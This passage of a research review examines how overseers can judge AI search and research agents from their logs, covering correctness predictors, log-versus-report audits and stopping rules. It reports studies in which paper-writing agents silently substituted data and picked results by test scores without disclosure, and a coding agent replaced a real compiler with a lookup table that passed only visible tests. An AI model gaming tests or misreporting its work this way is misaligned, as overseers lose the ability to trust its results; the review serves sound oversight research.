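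The main result was similar. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions for which the judge considered the evidence sufficient, but at only 0.12 with the number of tool calls. GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate, answering 64.0% of questions correctly with about 65 calls per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 calls per question and answered 61.5% correctly. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68–88% of the errors, even more than in the fixed collection.

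A sample of four agents can show only that the pattern points in the same direction. The judge may also have been more likely to call evidence sufficient when the agent made a convincing case, which would make the correlation look stronger. Labelled documents avoid this problem, but the web has too many documents to label them all.

### What an overseer can see

An overseer can measure some of these signals while an agent works on a new question, but others require the answer in advance.

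| What the overseer needs | Signals | Link with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| An answer key with labelled documents | Evidence coverage; whether the agent found a key document | Very strong |
| Only the log | Number of searches and pages opened; repeated queries; batching; the agent's stated confidence | Mostly weak or inconsistent; stronger for confidence at the end |
| An LLM judge | Whether a search added a useful fact; whether the evidence is sufficient; which searches the answer relies on | Moderate to strong |

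Evidence coverage is the strongest signal, but it is unavailable in deployment. To calculate it, the overseer must know which documents support the right answer, and anyone who knows that could check the answer directly. Coverage is still useful for testing an agent before release, because it shows whether the agent failed to find the evidence or found it and failed to use it. Once the agent is answering real questions, the overseer has to rely on the log or on a judge's reading of it.

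LLM judges (language models that grade another model's work) can estimate some of what the labels measure. When Liu and Zhu had a model label the episodes on BrowseComp-Plus, the share it labeled useful correlated with accuracy across agents (0.71). *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed audit that tracks each claim an agent makes and marks where an unsupported or contradicted claim affects the answer. Such an audit might have caught GLM 5.1 explaining away the clues that didn't fit Uttarakhand.

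Another method is to check an answer against its own sources. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) had a model decide whether the web pages an agent cited met every requirement of the question. People reviewed 946 of these verdicts and agreed with 94.5% of them. But passing this check shows only that the cited pages support the answer. The doctor's first agent would pass because its misleading press release does say that the drug works.

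### Predicting correctness without the answer

Several recent studies try to use the log of a finished run to predict whether the agent's answer is correct. They usually report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 1,350 runs by five agents. The simplest used four numbers from the log: how many queries the agent made, how many pages it visited, how long the log was and how often it repeated a query. The most elaborate turned each log into a graph of how evidence reached the answer, using a language model to work out which earlier results each new query and each part of the answer depended on.

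The graph score combines three features. The evidence should have a structure that suits the question, such as a chain when each clue depends on the one before. The searches used for the answer should address the question's conditions. And the answer shouldn't rely on facts the agent supplied from memory.

| Questions | AUC from four log counts | AUC from evidence graph |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0.775 | 0.855 |
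| WebWalker-Hard | 0.737 | 0.840 |
| DeepSearchQA, clues that depend on each other | 0.553 | 0.844 |
| DeepSearchQA, clues that can be checked separately | 0.541 | 0.856 |

The simple counts worked fairly well on BrowseComp but were little better than chance on DeepSearchQA, so an overseer can't assume that a pattern from one set of questions will hold for another. The graph measures were more consistent. Counting topics in a log can also mislead. On BrowseComp, the share of the question's conditions that appeared anywhere in the agent's queries had an AUC of only 0.459. Counting only the conditions that appeared along the main path to the answer gave an AUC of 0.764. A drug-research agent that searches for failed trials and then ignores the results would look thorough by the simpler measure.

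The graph score correctly predicted whether the answer was right in 77.6% of runs. GPT-5.2 did so in 73.8% of runs when it read the entire log, and in 67.7% when it saw only the question, the answer and the list of queries. About 42% of the runs were correct, so calling every answer wrong would have been right about 58% of the time. With the full log, GPT-5.2 called answers wrong too often and recognised fewer than half of the correct runs.

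The graph method doesn't use the answer to the question it is scoring, but Sang and colleagues set its cut-off using other questions with known answers, separately for each agent and benchmark. An overseer would need a similar set of solved questions. Building a graph with GPT-5.2 also costs about $1.88 per run.

A well-organised search can still produce a wrong answer. One agent linked a BrowseComp question to the musician Bruno Mars without any evidence, then kept collecting information about him despite finding facts that contradicted the clues. Its run received a high score because the searches formed a coherent path. The error is similar to the one with the Himalayan bird, and a measure of structure alone can't detect it.

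**Stated confidence.** An overseer can also ask the agent how sure it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step on BrowseComp, a Chinese counterpart, and an exam of expert-level questions. Confidence at the last step predicted correct answers with an average AUC of 0.85, as good as the evidence graph's, though on different runs and questions. Halfway through a search, neither confidence nor any other signal they tested exceeded 0.60. Agents often changed direction during a search, so their earlier confidence concerned ideas they later abandoned.

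The confidence ratings were far too high, averaging 65% at the end although only 31% of the runs were correct. This makes them more useful for ranking answers than as probabilities. When Li and colleagues flagged every finished run with a confidence below 90%, they caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. The signal is weak at the halfway point, which makes it hard for an overseer to decide when to interrupt a search.

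Developers with access to a model's internal calculations may be able to predict correct answers better than those who see only its outputs. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that methods based on those calculations gave the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and task tested.

### Hard questions or bad searches?

All these predictors may partly reflect how hard the question is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, gets an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But it uses no information from the runs themselves,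 so it can't distinguish a successful attempt at either task from a failed one.

In the larger datasets, which are mostly programming tasks, a predictor based only on task difficulty reached an AUC of up to 0.945, but its AUC was exactly 0.5 among repeated attempts at the same task. Monitors that used the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 on this same-task comparison, though signals improved later in the run.

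Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite a study of 9,374 programming runs in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were often longer. Liu and Zhu found the opposite for search, where the agents that answered a question correctly had searched less, so a long run may not mean the same thing in every kind of work.

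Sang and colleagues calculated AUCs separately for each agent, but each AUC still pools easy and hard questions. Their graph score may be lower on hard questions because the evidence is more scattered, so it could predict correct answers across questions even if it can't identify the best of several attempts at the same question. Li and colleagues' figures for final confidence also pool questions.

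A signal that only identifies hard questions can help an overseer decide which answers a person should check, but it can't help them choose between two agents that answered the same question, as the two drug agents did. To find a signal that can, developers would need to run an agent many times on each question and test whether the signal separates its correct attempts from its wrong ones.

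## What does the research log reveal that the finished report hides?

A grader needs an answer key to separate an agent's correct attempts from its wrong ones, and much of what people ask research agents to produce has none. A doctor might ask for a report on whether to prescribe the heart failure drug and receive twelve pages with dozens of claims, some of them matters of judgement. An agent that runs experiments may write a scientific paper. Evidence coverage, the strongest signal on short-answer questions, helps little here because nobody has listed the documents such a report needs. A reader can still check the claims and open the cited pages. But the finished document doesn't show what the agent found and left out, or how many analyses it tried before the one it presents, so an overseer needs the log as well.

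### Comparing the log with the report

*MiroEval* grades thirteen research agents on 70 text questions, and ten of them on another 30 questions that come with images, spreadsheets or other files. Language models do all the grading. They score each report's quality against criteria written for that question. Separately, they split the report into individual claims, search for evidence on each one and record the share that the evidence supports.

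A report can score well for quality but poorly for factual accuracy. On the text questions, the agent Kimi-K2.5 had the second-highest score for report quality (75.7 out of 100) but the third-lowest for factual accuracy (65.4). Manus-1.6-Max had the lowest quality score (55.4) but scored 72.6 for accuracy.

Another grader examines the log. It breaks the log into steps, such as searching, reading and revising a plan, and lists the main findings that emerged along the way. It then scores the search on five dimensions:

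- **Search breadth:** whether the agent covered enough sources, viewpoints and subtopics
- **Analytical depth:** whether it followed up what it found
- **Progressive refinement:** whether it improved its earlier conclusions as evidence came in
- **Critical thinking:** whether it judged how reliable its sources were and dealt with weak or conflicting evidence
- **Efficiency:** whether it avoided repeated queries, circular paths and material it never used

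On the text questions, all thirteen agents scored higher on breadth than on depth. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest breadth score, 79.1, but scored only 58.8 on depth, which suggests that it gathered many sources and followed up few of them.

The grader also compares the log with the report. One score covers whether the agent's main findings reached the reader. It falls if the agent discovered that the drug trial had changed its main goal and the report never mentions it. Another score covers whether the search supports the report's main conclusions. It falls if the report calls the drug safe for people with kidney disease and the agent never looked into kidney disease. A further score covers whether the agent noticed and resolved contradictions between its sources.

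On the text questions, the agents scored 59.6 to 87.0 from log to report but only 36.8 to 63.3 from report to log, and each agent scored 20 to 34 points lower in the second direction. The agents reported most of what they had found, but they also added a good deal that isn't accounted for in their logs.

The extra material could be invented, recalled from the model's original training, or produced by reasoning that the company's interface doesn't display. The scores don't show which it is, and in all three cases an overseer can't use the log to check the claim. The scores are also ratings, not percentages of claims. When the researchers regraded six of the agents with a different company's model, the process scores rose by 17 to 21 points, but the agents' overall ranking stayed the same.

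One case study asked which companies had hired the most graduates from China's elite universities, excluding public-sector jobs. MiroThinker-H1 decided early to count only company jobs, found that many universities' figures mixed company and public-sector jobs, and concluded that the public evidence could support a list of likely major employers but not a reliable top ten. Two other versions of the same agent drew conclusions that went beyond what they had established, even though one of them had gathered more local evidence. A reader who saw only the reports, without comparing them with the research behind them, might well have preferred the more confident ones.

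### Do better logs go with better reports?

*MiroEval* reports a correlation of 0.88 between an agent's process score and the quality of its results. Result quality is the average of report quality and factual accuracy. It excludes the process score, so the correlation doesn't come from counting the same number twice. The published scores for the text questions give a slightly lower correlation of 0.86, and they can also be used to compare different parts of the process score.

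| Process measure | Correlation with report quality | Correlation with factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process score | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Search breadth | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Traceability from report to log | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Agents that searched more widely tended to write better-rated reports, but breadth was less closely linked to accuracy. Agents whose conclusions had support in the log tended to be accurate. With thirteen agents, the difference between 0.50 and 0.82 could be chance, but an overseer would expect it, because researching a claim gives the agent at least one chance to find that it's wrong.

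The overall correlation is less certain than it looks. A standard calculation gives a range of about 0.59 to 0.96, but it treats the thirteen agents as unrelated, and three of them are versions of MiroThinker. Without those three, the correlation falls to 0.77. OpenAI's models did all the main grading, so a bias they share could raise the process and outcome scores together. A more capable model will also tend to search and write better, so the correlation can't show whether the same agent writes a more accurate report when it searches more carefully.

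MiroMind, the company that created the benchmark, also makes MiroThinker-H1, the agent that ranks first. MiroThinker-H1 leads OpenAI's agent by 77.5 to 76.7 on the text questions. That lead comes from the half of the questions that follow patterns in what testers had asked MiroMind's own product, where MiroThinker-H1 led by 1.8 points. OpenAI's agent led by 0.3 points on the other half, which an automated pipeline generated from current web trends.

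To check the graders, five people ranked ten of the agents on five questions, and their ranking was close to the automated one. But they saw the report and the log together and gave a single ranking for both, so the exercise doesn't test the process scores separately.

### Grading the log with an answer key

TRACE, the framework in which Chen and colleagues described the "high-score illusion", also grades the log, but only for questions with a known answer. Let $A$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score for a run is

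$$U = A \cdot E^{\,w_E} \cdot C^{\,w_C},$$

where $E$ measures efficiency, $C$ measures the quality of the reasoning, and $w_E$ and $w_C$ set how much each one counts. A wrong answer scores zero however good the search was. *MiroEval*'s process score, by contrast, can reward a sound search that ends in a mistake.

The quality term $C$ combines two things. One is how quickly the agent gets back to useful pages after meeting misleading ones, some of which the researchers planted on purpose. The other is how well the cited evidence supports each claim in the answer. If $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the evidence supports claim $i$, an answer with $N$ claims gets the geometric mean

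$$G = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}.$$

Suppose three claims each have a support probability of 0.95 and a fourth has 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.73, but the geometric mean is 0.46, because one invented claim lowers the geometric mean much more than it lowers the average.

TRACE scores each step by how much closer it brings the agent to the known answer. It converts each page and the correct answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures their similarity. A page counts as useful only if it is more similar to the answer than every earlier page. This method works badly for steps that check an earlier finding. If the drug does work, the press release already resembles the correct answer, so the registry entry that confirms it may add nothing to the score. TRACE would probably give the first drug agent, which stopped at the press release, a better efficiency score than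 the one that went on to check.

The framework ranks some agents differently than accuracy alone would. Among the open-source agents that Chen and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the most questions correctly, 65.8%, but averaged 0.65 on the framework's score. AgentFounder-30B answered 60.1% correctly but averaged 0.81, with better marks for both efficiency and evidence. These averages presumably cover only correct runs, since a formula that gives zero to every wrong answer could hardly produce an average of 0.81 for an agent that was wrong 40% of the time.

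### Where errors enter a search

A single process score doesn't show an overseer where a search went wrong. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through the runs of five commercial agents and one open-source agent. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions. Half require reports and half require short answers, and the researchers altered 25 of the short-answer questions so that no answer exists. The commercial agents don't provide structured logs, so the researchers rebuilt their runs from what the agents' web pages displayed.

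They sorted the errors into four types. The rates below are the lowest and highest among the agents.

| Error type | What the agent does | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Makes a claim that nothing it retrieved supports | 10–15% of claims |
| | Cites a source that doesn't support the claim | 7–21% of claims |
| Noise-induced | Uses weaker evidence and passes over better evidence it has retrieved | Score of 0.10–0.48, where 1 is worst |
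| Intent | Ignores a condition in the question | 4–28% of conditions |
| | Takes a step that misreads the question | 0.4–4% of steps |
| Propagation | Takes a step that builds on an earlier error | 0.2–2% of steps |

Zhan and colleagues picked 75 of the questions because two other agents had made many errors on them, so these rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see. The rates for intent and propagation also leave out Grok, whose web page doesn't show its plans.

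A careful reader could find some of these errors without the log, by opening a cited page and seeing that it doesn't support the claim, or by comparing the report with the question and noticing a condition the agent ignored. But the report won't include evidence the agent retrieved and then ignored. If the registry entry came up in the drug agent's results and the agent wrote its report from the press release anyway, a reader could learn this only from the log.

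An error is more damaging if later steps rely on it. Zhan and colleagues called an error a source error if a later error followed from it. In runs by Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of source errors came in the first third of the run. The open-source agent, from Salesforce, made more of its errors near the end.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the early concentration. An error near the start has more steps after it, and so more chances to be a source. If errors fell evenly across a run and any two were equally likely to be linked, the earlier one would be in the first third in

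$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9}$$

of the pairs, or about 56%. A share of 57% is therefore weak evidence that the agents are especially careless at the start. Checking the first few claims in a log still makes sense, because everything after them can inherit their mistakes.

The agents also relied heavily on what they found first. Later in a run, they used far fewer retrieved passages and tended to pass over more good evidence, even when the later pages were more relevant to the question. Some of this may be sensible, since a relevant page can repeat what the agent already knows. But the same habit would lead an agent that opens a press release first to give too little weight to the registry entry it finds afterwards.

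Zhan and colleagues grouped passages with similar content and looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups in each run. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and each of the six agents ignored a larger share of the small groups. The researchers conclude that agents prefer evidence that many sources repeat to equally relevant evidence that few contain. That would be a serious fault in an agent that finds twenty copies of a press release and one registry entry.

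But this counting method could produce the same pattern even if agents had no preference. A group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger groups had more chances to count. If each passage had a 5% chance of being used, an agent would ignore a group of two 90% of the time and a group of five 77% of the time.

Their score for ignored evidence has a related problem. An ignored group adds a penalty of

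$$P = \frac{S \times N}{R},$$

where $S$ is the number of passages in the group, $R$ is its rank by relevance, and $N$ is the number of less relevant groups that the agent did use. Suppose the drug agent retrieves four groups. The registry entry ranks first and has one passage, and the press release copies rank second and have 20. An agent that ignores only the registry entry gets a penalty of $1 \times 3 / 1 = 3$. An agent that ignores only the copies gets $20 \times 2 / 2 = 20$. An overseer who used this score would penalise the better judgement more heavily.

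An agent can score well on the short-answer questions with a bad method. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions, the best result of the six, but it gave no answer to 80% of all the questions and answered none of the answerable ones correctly. Google's agent, by contrast, treated every unanswerable question as answerable.

### The analyses a paper leaves out

An agent that runs experiments searches by trying analyses and keeping some of them. The number it tried affects how far to trust the one it reports. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If there is no real effect and the agent runs $n$ independent tests at that level, the chance of at least one false positive is

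$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance threshold is 5% for one test, 23% for five independent tests and 64% for 20. Suppose a heart failure drug does nothing and an agent tests its effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, from sleep to blood sugar. The agent will probably find a statistically significant effect on at least one of them. If its paper reports only that outcome, a reader sees the same result that a single planned test would have given.

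A reader who knows about all 20 tests can correct for them by requiring each one to meet a threshold of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%. If the paper leaves out the number of tests, the reader can find it only in the log.

Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the measured score. Suppose an agent builds 20 machine-learning models that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Luck makes their scores vary by about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores about 72.7% on average, even though it is no better than the rest.

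Machine-learning researchers guard against this by splitting their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between candidates, and keep the third (the test set) for a final measurement. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether two systems that write entire papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, followed this rule. They invented a classification task using sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

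One test for selective reporting used five attempts from a system's own logs, chosen so that they ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. It then reversed the order of the test results and left everything else unchanged. A system that chose properly would pick the same attempt both times. Both systems tended to favour attempts with strong test results, even when training or validation results were weak. Choosing this way inflates the score, which then appears in the paper as if it were a fair final measurement.

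The systems also changed their data without reporting it. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so an honest method should score at most about 70%. Agent Laboratory reported 71.0% in one run, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run it replaced the data with a synthetic set, citing faster training or prototyping in the log. Neither paper mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2 made similar substitutions in five runs and sometimes left them out of its papers.

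The choice of datasets can also mislead readers. The researchers asked each system to pick four of 20 datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of their difficulty. A finished paper would name the chosen datasets but wouldn't show that the system had passed over 16 others or why.

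Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the systems' work for faults like these. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. This is the most direct evidence that logs reveal faults hidden in the finished paper. The researchers recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated papers. Even with both, about a quarter of the auditor's verdicts were wrong, and it was looking for known types of fault. Logs are likely to help an overseer less with faults that nobody has thought to look for, or when the logs are incomplete or misleading.

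### Longer searches and first attempts

If a first attempt is poor, an agent with more time might be expected to improve it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested this with coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. Each agent could see a set of tests that checked the program's features one at a time, and it kept revising its program to pass more of them. The researchers kept back a second set that used the same features in combination. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ are the shares of each set that a program passes, the gap is

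$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Nearly all the programs did well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap often grew as the search went on, because each extra attempt also gave the agent another chance to find a program that passed the visible tests for the wrong reasons.

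In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. It first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software kept the table because it chose by visible score. Someone who read the final code could discover that it was a fake, but they would need the log to learn that the agent had already written a real compiler and the search had discarded it.

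Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, an agent built features separately that then failed to work together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, although much of it looks like ordinary poor engineering. Making the visible tests more demanding cut the gap between visible and hidden test scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

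An agent can also try too little. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, the leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee. On research tasks, they tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it harder to recognise when a first attempt needed replacing.

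The number of attempts in a log is therefore ambiguous, as the number of searches was on short-answer questions. One attempt may mean a well-planned test or a failure to look further, and 20 may mean careful development or a hunt for a lucky result. Readers can tell which if the log also records how the agent chose among its attempts. The test score is a fair measurement if the agent compared 20 models on validation data and then ran the best one once on the test set, but not if it tried two models on the test set and reported the better score.

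## Can an overseer tell whether an agent stopped at the right time?

An agent under-searches if it stops before it has the evidence it needs, and over-searches if it continues after that. Its log doesn't show which it did, because the log ends where the search did. In the clean-checks example, the best stopping point depended on quantities that an overseer rarely knows, such as how often a check exposes an error. Developers therefore use stopping rules based on things that are easier to measure.

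| Stopping rule | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Searches, tokens or time used | Easy and hard questions get the same limit |
| Falling yield | How much recent searches have added | An agent that is stuck looks like one that has found everything |
| Confidence | How sure the agent is of its answer | An agent can be sure on partial or misleading evidence |
| Coverage | Whether each part of the question has supporting evidence | The list of parts may be incomplete, and the evidence may be false |

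### Agents err in both directions

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, have no proper answer. Giving the models a search tool raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

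The pages that a search returns help explain the fall. The models declined to answer an unanswerable question at least 89% of the time when all the relevant pages indicated that it had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer. Only 13–22% of the pages the models retrieved indicated that a question had no answer, since people seldom publish a page to record that something is unknown.

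The model o4-mini responded correctly to 57.4% of all the questions with no searches and 60.9% with a limit of three searches. No higher limit did better, and raising the limit from three to 19 nearly doubled the cost of each correct response.

Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. For each question a model got right, they cut its searches short to find the smallest number that still produced a correct response. On average, six models made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%. Like TRACE's efficiency score, this method gives no credit for confirming an answer that was already right. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount of searching depends on the task, and that a medical diagnosis justifies more than a casual conversation.

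Other agents stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write software documentation, cites a study in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model given a multi-stage research task wrote down a hypothesis and what would falsify it, then ended its run after about 65 seconds without running an experiment.

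### Fixed budgets

A fixed budget limits the searches, tokens or time an agent can use. An overseer can enforce it exactly, but can't tell from an agent stopping at the limit whether it had what it needed.

Agents that know their budget may use all of it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that require two facts, and eight actions to answer each one. They could secretly break the agents' search tool so that it returned paragraphs belonging to other questions. When told the limit and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong, three small models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action if the tool was broken throughout. Doubling the limit moved their answers to the sixteenth action, and the models made about twice as many tool calls without being more successful.

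### Falling yield

A falling-yield rule ends the search when recent results have added little. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, define one precisely. They give search $l$ a utility of

$$U_l = 0.5\,N_l + 0.5\,E_l.$$

The novelty $N_l$ is low when the new passages resemble ones the agent retrieved earlier. The effectiveness $E_l$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the new evidence raised the model's probability of giving the known correct answer. The agent receives an instruction to stop searching as soon as

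$$\max(U_{l-1},\, U_l) < 0.2,$$

which means after two weak searches in a row.

The rule resembles the giving-up-time rule, under which a forager leaves a patch after a set time without a find. Both allow for a short run of bad luck, and both use a fixed threshold instead of comparing the patch with what is available elsewhere, as the marginal value theorem requires. But a forager that leaves one patch moves to another, whereas this agent stops searching altogether. Two poor searches are a good reason to try a different source, but they justify answering only if other sources would be no better, and the rule includes no check for that.

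Suppose the drug agent has read the press release and its next two searches return rewritten copies of it. If each copy has a novelty of 0.1 and no effect on the answer, each has a utility of 0.05, so the agent stops without opening the registry. An irrelevant page with a novelty of 0.4 would have kept the search going, even though it contributed nothing.

Xiong and colleagues applied the rule only during training, when they knew the correct answer. They gradually withdrew the instructions so that the finished agent would decide for itself when to answer. To test its decisions, they made it search once more after it had chosen to answer and, in a separate test, removed its last search. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key on two sets of questions.

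| Questions | Agent's own stopping point | One more search | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

The agent's stopping points were therefore about right on average, although it may have stopped too early on some questions and too late on others. This test is useful to developers, but it needs an answer key. Xiong and colleagues also trained a version whose measure of effectiveness doesn't use the correct answer. The measure is based on how much new evidence changes the model's probabilities for the possible answers and reduces its uncertainty. That version averaged 37.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the original. Its measure would also count a misleading page as effective if the page made the model surer of a wrong answer.

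Yield can fall while there is still plenty to find. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) followed seven agents step by step and found that they increasingly retrieved documents they had already seen. The paper attributes this partly to the agents' difficulty in moving away from the first relevant evidence they found. The researchers built a controller that tracks how many of the question's criteria the agent has satisfied, how many of the latest documents are new, how much the latest query differs from the one before, and whether that query is still on the subject. The controller can let the agent continue, stop it or redirect it, and the option to redirect brings the rule closer to what a forager does. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents with the controller made 14 fewer searches and their accuracy rose by 3%, on average.

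A system can also mistake a lack of change for a conclusion. Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, describes VerifyAgent, which checks research hypotheses against published papers. One copy of a model argues for a hypothesis, another argues against it, and a third marks each claim involved as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. If $m$ claims changed their status or shifted noticeably in confidence during a round, and $B_t$ and $B_{t+1}$ are the lists of claims before and after it, the change is

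$$\Delta = \frac{m}{\max(|B_t|, |B_{t+1}|)}.$$

The system starts another round if $\Delta$ is at least 0.10 and halts otherwise.

In 36 of 40 runs, the system halted because nothing had changed after the first round. Eze counted a stop as premature if more than 30% of the claims were still unresolved, which was true of 77.5% of the runs.

The test made this outcome likely. Between rounds, the system asks a human researcher to clarify unresolved points, but in the experiment every question got the same scripted reply that there was no additional context, so the system learned nothing new. Fixed budgets also did worse by the same standard, stopping prematurely in 87.5% of runs after one round and in 85% with a limit of three. Further debate over the same papers evidently settled very little. These runs needed new evidence, and the stopping rule could not trigger a new literature search.

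Another weakness of the formula, which Eze acknowledges, is that claims that enter or leave the list don't count towards $m$. If a registry entry shows that the company changed the trial's main goal, adding an eleventh claim to a list of ten, $\Delta$ is 0/11 and the system halts just after making its most important discovery.

### The agent's own confidence

A confidence rule ends the search when the agent's confidence seems high enough. It requires no list of evidence and adapts to each question, but it depends on confidence being low when the agent is likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues found that stated confidence was a poor guide halfway through a search, when a stopping rule would need it.

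*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested FLARE, which searches only when the model assigns a low probability to something it is writing, on three sets of questions that require facts from several pages. FLARE made 72–79% fewer searches than an agent with no added stopping rule. Its accuracy was almost the same on one set but 6.3 percentage points lower on HotpotQA and 3.2 points lower on MuSiQue. FLARE also writes its queries differently, so its stopping rule may not account for the whole loss. Still, the result fits a weakness of rules based on confidence. A model that has found only one of two necessary facts, or remembers something plausible, may assign a high probability to the rest of its answer and therefore not search.

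Agents also fail to act on the confidence they express. Zhang and colleagues had two small models estimate their chances of success if they answered immediately and if they continued. When their estimates favoured answering immediately, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 32 of 595 cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 267 of 2,443. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent kept searching because its confidence was low.

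### Coverage of what the question requires

A coverage rule asks whether the agent has found evidence for each part of the question. Roh and Han's system, HALT, adds such a rule to an existing agent without retraining it:

1. Before the search, it turns the question into a list of claims that need evidence.
2. After each search, a small language model compares every newly retrieved sentence with every claim and labels the pair a match, a partial match or neither.
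3. It keeps the best label that each claim has received so far.
4. It stops the agent once every claim has a match. Otherwise the search continues, up to a limit of eight rounds.

Suppose the question is whether the heart failure trial was designed to measure the result the company announced. The list would contain two claims, one about the result in the press release and one about the trial's main goal in the registry. Twenty copies of the press release would match only the first claim, so the search would continue, whereas a falling-yield rule would have stopped it.

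Roh and Han tested HALT with two kinds of list. They took the ideal lists from annotators' notes on the facts each question requires, but a new question would have no such notes. A small language model generated the other lists from the question alone. The table shows how much HALT shortened the searches of an agent built on a 3-billion-parameter (3B) model. The last column instead shows how often an agent built on a 7B model stopped before every claim on the ideal list had a match.

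| Questions | Searches saved with ideal lists | Searches saved with generated lists | 7B agent stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45% | 18% | 51% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37% | 17% | 64% |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 2% | 79% |

The 3B agent usually searched until it hit the limit, so there was a lot of searching to cut. Shortening the searches changed its accuracy by −0.9 to +1.5 percentage points. The worst case was HotpotQA with ideal lists, where Roh and Han could not rule out a loss of more than two points. Generated lists saved less because a vague or mistaken claim may never be matched, in which case the search continues.

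The 7B agent almost always stopped by itself, often too early. Roh and Han took the 511 HotpotQA questions on which it had stopped short and made it continue until it reached coverage or the eight-round limit. The share of exactly correct answers on these questions rose from 0.162 to 0.323. Across all the HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose by 8.2 points with ideal lists and 7.1 points with generated ones. This is the more valuable use of the rule for an overseer because it identifies runs worth continuing.

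But most of the improvement came from searching longer. When the flagged runs continued to the full eight rounds regardless of coverage, the share of correct answers reached 0.311, nearly as high. Only 57% of the flagged runs reached coverage. Those runs gained 26.2 points and the rest gained 2.7, but the gap may partly reflect that questions whose evidence is easy to find are also easier to answer.

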